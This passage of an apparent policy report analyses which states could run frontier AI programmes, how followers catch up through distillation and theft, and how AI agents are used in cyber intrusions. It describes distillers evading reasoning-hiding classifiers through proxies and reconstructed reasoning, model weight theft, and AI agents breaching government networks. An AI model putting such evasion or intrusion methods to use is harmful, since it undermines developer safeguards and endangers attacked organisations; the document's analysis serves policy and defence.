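| US defence, $997 billion | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.2–2.5% |
| Chinese defence, $314 billion | 0.4% | 2.7% | 4–8% |
| UK defence, $82 billion | 1.3% | 10% | 15–30% |
| French defence, $65 billion | 1.7% | 13% | 18–38% |
| Japanese defence, $55 billion | 2% | 15% | 22–45% |
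| US intelligence, $106 billion | 1% | 8% | 11–24% |
| NSA, perhaps $16 billion | 7% | 53% | 75–156% |

The expense alone does little to deter the United States, and China could also pay for a programme if it cared enough. Britain, France or Japan would have to give up a large part of its armed forces or find new money. The NSA could plausibly fit the smaller cluster into its budget. A full frontier programme would take most or all of that budget, so the agency would need extra money from Congress or the use of a company's models and machines.

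### What money alone does not buy

Even a rich government has to get its chips from a very short chain of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe the main links:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.
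- TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit, and no alternative comes near its scale or yield.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy.

China's experience shows that a government can spend heavily and still struggle to do without these companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that argues for tighter export controls on China, says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

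Huawei lags Nvidia in manufacturing as well as in memory supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, a combined gap of about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory, its older manufacturing processes would limit its computing output to about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also have buggy, poorly documented software, which is one reason Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

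American export policy may affect China's capacity more than another increase in Beijing's spending would. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The United States also depends on other countries. It relies on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and, for much of its memory, South Korea. It has good access to all three because their governments are friendly.

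A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build, so a government that ordered a copy of Colossus 2 today would get it around the end of 2028. By January 2028, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice Colossus 2's present capacity. Renting compute at short notice is faster but expensive. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

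A frontier programme also needs skilled people. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing The Economist, describes the United States and China as the leaders in top AI research, and Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class. A third country would probably have to recruit from a handful of companies whose staff have run very large training runs. More than a thousand employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so some might refuse to work on a programme that broke a limit.

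### Who owns the machines

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues, who studied about 500 large AI systems, found similar shares for early 2025, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The Chinese numbers are less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) counts only verified Chinese systems and treats the result as a lower bound.

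Companies' share of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as they built machines far larger than those of governments and universities. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

Few governments own machines on which they could start a frontier programme immediately. The United States is better placed than others because the five largest owners of such machines are American companies. It could buy their capacity, or perhaps requisition it in an emergency, without building anything. A data centre in Europe or the Gulf that belongs to one of these companies counts towards the host country's share of the world's compute, but the host may not be able to use it if the US government objects.

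Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the regional shares apply to that total, all countries other than the United States and China would together have between three and four million chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million.

### Which states could do it

The United States can build at the frontier now, and China is the only other state that could within the next few years. China's position is weaker than its budget suggests. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. That puts the total at about two million, only slightly more than OpenAI was using. Beijing could support one laboratory on the American scale by pooling its companies' chips, but it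 would have to take those chips off all their other work. Chinese companies also have less money to invest. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Even so, Anthropic, which competes with them, puts the American lead at only several months or more.

Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates form a second group that could probably stay a year or two behind. Canada, India and Israel are less certain candidates. This is a judgement based on their means, since none of them has yet run a national programme of this size. A few hundred thousand chips would cost them about $2 billion to $4 billion a year, plus staff. Each also has existing strengths. For example, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, France has the AI company Mistral, and South Korea has two of the three makers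 of high-bandwidth memory. The Gulf states have money and energy but would need to import most of their researchers.

European governments could afford more together, since Britain, France and Germany alone spent about $235 billion on defence in 2024. They would first have to agree on who would run the programme and where. Every state in this group would also be buying chips that depend on American designs or on other countries' factories. If the United States and the suppliers' governments had joined a limit, they could block these states' programmes by refusing to sell them chips.

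Most other states could not come close to running a frontier programme. Russia spent about $149 billion on defence in 2024, more than any country in the second group, but Western sanctions prevent it from legally buying advanced chips. Iran and North Korea face the same obstacle and have much less money. Smaller democracies can buy chips freely but would struggle to pay for hundreds of thousands of them and to hire the people to use them. For these states, an open-weight model made by someone else is a much cheaper option.

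### Whether falling costs will lengthen the list

The list may be too short, because any given level of ability soon becomes cheap. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to be widely available in less than a year. A latecomer can also skip some of the experiments that failed for earlier developers. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it.

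While the race continues, though, frontier training runs grow faster than computing gets cheaper. The compute used in these runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and their cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. If a frontier run costs $300 million today, cheaper chips would cut the cost of the same run to about $90 million in three years, but on current trends a run at the new frontier would then cost almost $13 billion. Many more countries would have today's best technology, but fewer could afford the best available by then. The trend may not last. The combined capital spending of the five big cloud companies is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so they would need to borrow more to keep it up.

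If a shared limit holds the leading states at today's level, more governments will be able to afford to pass that level each year. With chips improving at the present rate, the $30 billion of computing equipment in a one-gigawatt cluster could be matched for about $4 billion after five years, before counting any gain from algorithms. Britain or Japan could then afford a cluster that only a superpower or a giant company can easily pay for today.

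Chip prices might fall more slowly if a limit reduced demand for better chips, and the draft treaty's restrictions on algorithm research would slow the savings from better algorithms. Control over chip sales would matter more than price, because a government with $4 billion still needs someone to sell it the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think regulators could track new chips, however small a cluster the limit forbids, because so few factories make them. Their method works less well for chips that buyers already own, which would be enough for more and more programmes as algorithms improved.

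## How states behind the frontier catch up cheaply, and what happens if the leader slows down

The costs given so far are for a state that does all the work itself. A state behind the frontier can avoid much of that work through fast following, which means catching up cheaply by using what the leader has already built, published, sold or failed to protect. Most of these methods help a follower get closer to the leader but do little to help it overtake. If the United States slowed down, China's progress would therefore depend partly on how much of that progress comes from fast following.

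### Six ways to follow

**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model can answer questions, show its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at a task, according to the think tank CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The weaker model's developer saves most on reinforcement learning. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for techniques of this kind, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

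The follower still needs a large base model, because small models learn less from a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. The follower also needs to do its own reinforcement learning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come afterwards.

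Chinese companies distil on a large scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities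 over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls distillation widely accepted in the industry, which is true. OpenAI offers customers tools for it, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to build an open model. The American complaint is about how the models were accessed, since the companies' terms forbid using them to train competitors and the campaigns relied on fraudulent accounts.

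**Open-weight models** save a follower the cost of training, because anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, so this helps China less than it helps countries that can start from a Chinese model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A country that downloads one still needs chips to run it and can't make the next one itself. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed, so the supply may also shrink.

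**Published methods** save a follower some failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute. But a follower has to work out which details matter, then spend perhaps three months on a training run. Meanwhile the leader keeps advancing, and it can read the follower's papers too.

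**Second-hand datasets and training environments** save money. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, frontier companies pay a premium for new ones, and suppliers often sell them more widely some months later at a far lower price. A follower that waits can spend the savings elsewhere, but the leader will have had months to use the material first.

Chinese companies can **rent foreign compute** to use chips that they can't legally import, without paying to build a data centre. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

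Renters do not control their access to computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies from renting large amounts of it overseas, and some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses overseas access entirely, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

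**Espionage** could save the most. A thief who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets the finished model without paying for the training. In a 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that AI companies can't currently prevent a well-resourced state from doing this. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model at scale. But a stolen model that could do AI research might help build its own successor, so theft could conceivably put a follower ahead of the leader.

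### How far behind China is, and how far behind it would be alone

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark scores, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures usually measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. Estimating how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier requires a forecast, and the answer may be different.

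The lead is probably longer than seven months, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (Z.ai) has warned that the gap may be widening because American companies hold many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for unreleased models.

The Institute for Progress approaches the question through compute. By its estimate, which ChinaTalk summarises, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Going by how ability has grown with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

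lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

The institute then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half the lead. This equals two doublings, so distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the seven months Epoch AI observes. ChinaTalk adds 6.5 months to the observed seven to estimate that China would lag by 13 to 14 months if it could not follow the leader. Including the two months for unreleased models would make the lag 15 or 16 months.

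The match with the observed gap is weaker support than it seems, because other combinations also produce it. In August, Fist and colleagues put the American compute advantage at about tenfold, and the institute later put it at sixteenfold. The table applies the formula to both ratios.

| What distillation is worth to China | Lead if the US has 16 times the compute | Lead if the US has 10 times the compute |
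|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 months | 10.8 months |
| Twice the compute | 9.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Four times the compute | 6.5 months | 4.3 months |

If the true compute ratio is ten, distillation needs to make up only about four months to explain the observed lag. It is also uncertain how much time a given compute advantage is equivalent to. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, while the institute's rate gives 11 months.

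The least certain number is the value of distillation. In Epoch AI's comparison, distilling R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch AI concludes only that a several-fold saving across a broad set of abilities is possible. Measuring the effect directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outside analysts don't have.

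Other estimates are similar but not independent. A report by Fist and colleagues cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months to the lead. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report, separately said that the gap could almost double without distillation. The 6.5-month figure leaves out stolen secrets, second-hand data and published methods, so following the leader is probably worth somewhat more overall, according to ChinaTalk.

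### How well the defences work

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of these defences, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (via The Business Times).

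Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell those customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

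AI agents are harder still to protect. When Claude writes software for a customer, it usually edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the customer can see what it does even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can collect these actions, run tests to find which ones produced working code, and train on those. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on this type of coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report. Coding agents can also help build better AI and attack computer systems, so the defences are weak in an area where a rival's progress would worry Washington most.

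### If American companies slowed down

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed. ChinaTalk considers two scenarios.

In the first case, the government restricts what companies can use, for instance by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a sizable part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. By the formula above, halving American compute would take about three months off the lead, and cutting compute by three quarters would take off six and a half, which is nearly all of a seven-month lead.

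These losses would happen only once, because they come from a single cut, after which compute would grow on both sides as before. A fixed cap on American compute, however, would keep shrinking the lead as long as China's compute kept growing.

In the second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. Abilities continue to grow inside the companies, so this isn't pacing. Suppose following saves China six months and American companies delay their releases by another six. Chinese laboratories then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' public models may hardly change, while the gap between China's best model and America's best unreleased one holds or widens. American companies would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese rivals. The result also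 depends on good security, because unreleased models can still be stolen.

The lag estimates allow a rough calculation of what a long slowdown would do, which neither scenario shows. The table gives the time Chinese laboratories would take to catch up at their present speed in two cases. In the first, they start from where they are, seven months behind. In the second, they lose every benefit of following and start from where they would be on their own, 13.5 months behind.

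| Speed of American progress | China keeps the benefits of following | China loses them all |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of today's | 28 months | 54 months |
| Half of today's | 14 months | 27 months |
| Halted | 7 months | 13.5 months |

The actual outcome would probably fall between the two columns. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from existing American models for a while, but they would have fewer new ones to learn from. In the institute's model, losing distillation sets a follower back once but does not permanently slow it, so the follower always catches up if the leader halts for long enough.

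### Reasons to expect faster followers

China may depend on American models less than these estimates assume. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress, citing published innovations that American researchers recognise. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, reportedly in part because copying Claude would make it hard to surpass.

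Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that the large Chinese companies also have more data of their own, so they need distillation less than the start-ups do. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* adds that Chinese experts could write comparable training data, and that laboratories prefer distillation mainly because it is cheaper. If so, cutting off access would raise the follower's costs and delay it, but not stop it.

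Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with less compute will innovate faster than those with more, because less compute means fewer experiments. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. That record is good evidence about what happens while the leader keeps advancing, but weaker evidence about a slowdown, because Chinese companies have never had the chance to catch a leader that was holding back.

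Domestic chips could matter more over several years. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), and Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 critical for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Memory is still a serious obstacle. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

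According to the formula, Chinese laboratories would have to quadruple their compute relative to American laboratories to close the present gap, assuming they could still distil. For now, they are more likely to fall further behind. Losing all their rented compute, nearly a quarter of their total, would set China as a whole back by a little over a month. Moonshot would be set back much more because it relies heavily on foreign data centres.

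### Whether the United States needs an agreement

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China in order to regulate. The estimates support this for a short or mild slowdown. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. One such wait would fit within a seven-month lead, but waits before every new generation would add up, and the United States would have to watch how much of its lead remained.

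A bigger lead would allow a longer slowdown. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Fist and colleagues mention a best case of more than two years. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If officials treat every lead as too small, they won't slow down just because better defences against distillation have extended the US lead.

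By contrast, the halt in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty could last for decades. If only the United States observed it, China would catch up in roughly 7 to 14 months, on the figures above. China could then go further and run the risks that the halt was supposed to prevent. For a halt of that length, the United States would need China's agreement or some way to force China to stop.

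If both countries did agree to a limit, fast following would help other states reach it cheaply but would help them much less in passing it, because nobody would be publishing better methods or selling access to stronger models. A state that broke the limit would have to pay for its own failed experiments and would need longer to gain a useful lead, which would give others more time to find its programme. It could avoid much of this expense and delay by stealing from a programme that had already passed the limit, either one hidden by a rival or one allowed under a national-security exemption.

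## What a state acting alone could do with advanced AI in cyber operations

A state's gain from its own programme (G in the compliance condition) depends on what it could do with a better model than its rivals have. The best evidence comes from offensive cyber operations, in which a state enters, spies on or damages another party's computer systems without permission. States ran such operations long before AI, and hackers linked to China now use AI agents in them. But a government deciding whether to break a limit should count as a gain only what it could not do with the models the limit allows.

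### The stages of an intrusion

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an attack on a network into seven stages. The attackers study the target, get into one machine and set up a way to return. They then collect passwords or other credentials, use them to gain wider permissions, move to other machines and reach their objective, typically control of the whole network. They can then copy files or shut systems down.

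Attackers often rely on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and an exploit, which is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so it has no patch. Many attackers don't need a zero-day. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ordinary ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

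AI sped up parts of one campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The security company Kaspersky found that the attackers had broken in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then gone quiet for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). They then installed an AI agent, which secured its access within two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it needed less than an hour to move between machines, collect credentials and export a database. People still chose the targets and set the goals.

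### Tests on simulated networks

To measure how much of this a model can do alone, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has it attack a simulated network, known as a cyber range. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

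Both ranges were undefended, and AISI had planted weaknesses in them. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong protections and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two had. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

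| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

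A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, an agency could buy nearly 6,000 runs for $1 million. The model may still fail sometimes, even though it succeeded in all twelve runs, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time.

The test conditions also made the task easier for the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network ran automated protection software but had no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether the models could break in from outside or evade a competent security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's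 deputy technology chief, made the same point, but he also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact pace is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the latest models solve nearly all of them.

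Booz Allen goes further than AISI. It claims, based on its own Cyber Weapon Index, that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network without help. It concludes that the United States must build and keep "cyber overmatch". Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it stands to profit if officials agree. It has also had to replace some of the index's original rankings after testing newer models.

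### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI looked at the public evidence on Mythos Preview and combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

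It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview and 22 with an earlier Claude model, though the two searches covered different versions of the browser.

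Some evidence casts doubt on how capable and how unusual Anthropic's Mythos Preview is. For the maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it unprompted. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has argued that Mythos is not uniquely capable.

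Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this part of the work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That would still be very useful to an intelligence agency with few experts, because they would spend less time checking reported flaws.

Later results suggest that newer models find more zero-days. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found and exploited several that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Some were in mobile devices and widely used software, including a database system.

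### Attacks that hackers have carried out with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state group. The group used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of its operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic counted about 30 targets and said the group got into only a few of them.

A hacking campaign against Taiwan in July 2026 became public in August. The Israeli company Dream found evidence of it in an online archive of 1,395 files. Over four days, up to eight AI agents at a time mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*. They then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. When one approach failed, the system assigned another agent to look for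 an alternative.

Dream calls this the first autonomous attack on a government that it has observed from end to end. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry instead describes it as a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry also said the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident. Dream considers a Chinese connection highly probable because the operators wrote in simplified Chinese, but it has not named a group or a government.

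The evidence about ARTEX is better, because several organisations have studied it separately. ARTEX is a free framework for running AI agents that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves. Over 11 days from 17 October, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China used it with a single controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got inside nine of them.

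The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and used familiar techniques. In one attack on a Greek government body, they used security keys from 2022 that nobody seems to have changed. Planning another intrusion took about 1.4 billion input tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run on DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19. At that rate, the planning would have cost about $17.

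Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that by early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 control panels for the AI tool ARTEX exposed on the internet. On 4 December The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably used ARTEX against systems belonging to the CIA, the FBI and the US Agriculture Department, according to Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool*. The CIA system was unclassified, and nobody has established how serious the breaches were. China denies involvement.

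Smaller groups can do this too. Trend Micro, a security company, tracks one that used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026.

### More espionage

The most likely gain for a state acting alone is more spying. An agency normally has to choose its targets because it has a limited number of skilled operators. If AI agents do most of the work, the same operators can try hundreds of organisations and follow up wherever an agent gets in. A low success rate matters little when each attempt takes few resources and a failure seldom has consequences for the attacker.

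But the ARTEX campaign did not need a secret frontier model. A better model might help a state break into well-defended targets, such as military contractors and the AI companies whose models it might steal. The RAND Corporation judged that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are still vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers, although RAND did not have access to Anthropic's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

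Advances in mathematics could also help spies. On 2 December the NSA said that discoveries by leading AI companies, which it did not describe, pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. If one state learned to break a common form of encryption and kept this secret, it could read messages it had intercepted years earlier, which no patch would protect.

### Disruption of infrastructure

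The NCSC expects an AI-powered attack on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and thinks China is probably best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for decades and that attackers can now find on a much larger scale. He does not think AI has created new ways to attack.

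There is less evidence for this gain than for the gain in espionage. Mythos Preview succeeded three times on Cooling Tower, but that was an undefended simulation. The Taiwan campaign reached energy companies, with no reported loss of power. Some online services of Britain's benefits department were down for days after an AI-powered hack, but Engadget does not name the attacker.

Sabotage is also harder to benefit from than spying. A spy gains from each successful intrusion straight away, while a government that could turn off a rival's electricity would seldom want to do so outside a war, for fear of retaliation. Until a war began, it would have to keep its access through every software update and password change. A better model could help it regain lost access, and that ability might be more useful in a crisis than the original intrusion.

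### A stock of unknown flaws

A state could also use a strong model to collect zero-days and save them for later. Such a stock loses value as other people find the same flaws. If others have a chance p of finding any given flaw in a month, the number still unknown after t months is

flaws left = flaws at the start × (1 − p)^t

The table starts with 100 flaws. The monthly chances are invented.

| Chance that others find a flaw each month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months |
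|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89 | 78 | 62 |
| 5% | 74 | 54 | 29 |
| 20% | 26 | 7 | fewer than 1 |

When defenders get models as good as the attacker's, p rises and the stock runs down quickly. The state can replace the flaws it loses only as long as its model finds ones that the defenders' models miss. Using a flaw also shortens its useful life, because the victim may discover how the attackers got in. A state would therefore save its best zero-days for its most important targets and use old passwords and unpatched machines for the rest.

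### Whether a lead in models lasts

Defenders have some reasons for optimism. They can search their own source code, which an attacker may not have, and repair what they find. Two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities before others had the model. After the Firefox search, Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, thought that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively.

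That works best for software with a rich or attentive maker. A patch protects only those who install it, and hospitals and power companies often run old equipment that they cannot easily update. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours instead of days, which few will manage soon. But any attacker with a decent model can exploit these old weaknesses, so they give little advantage to the state with the best one.

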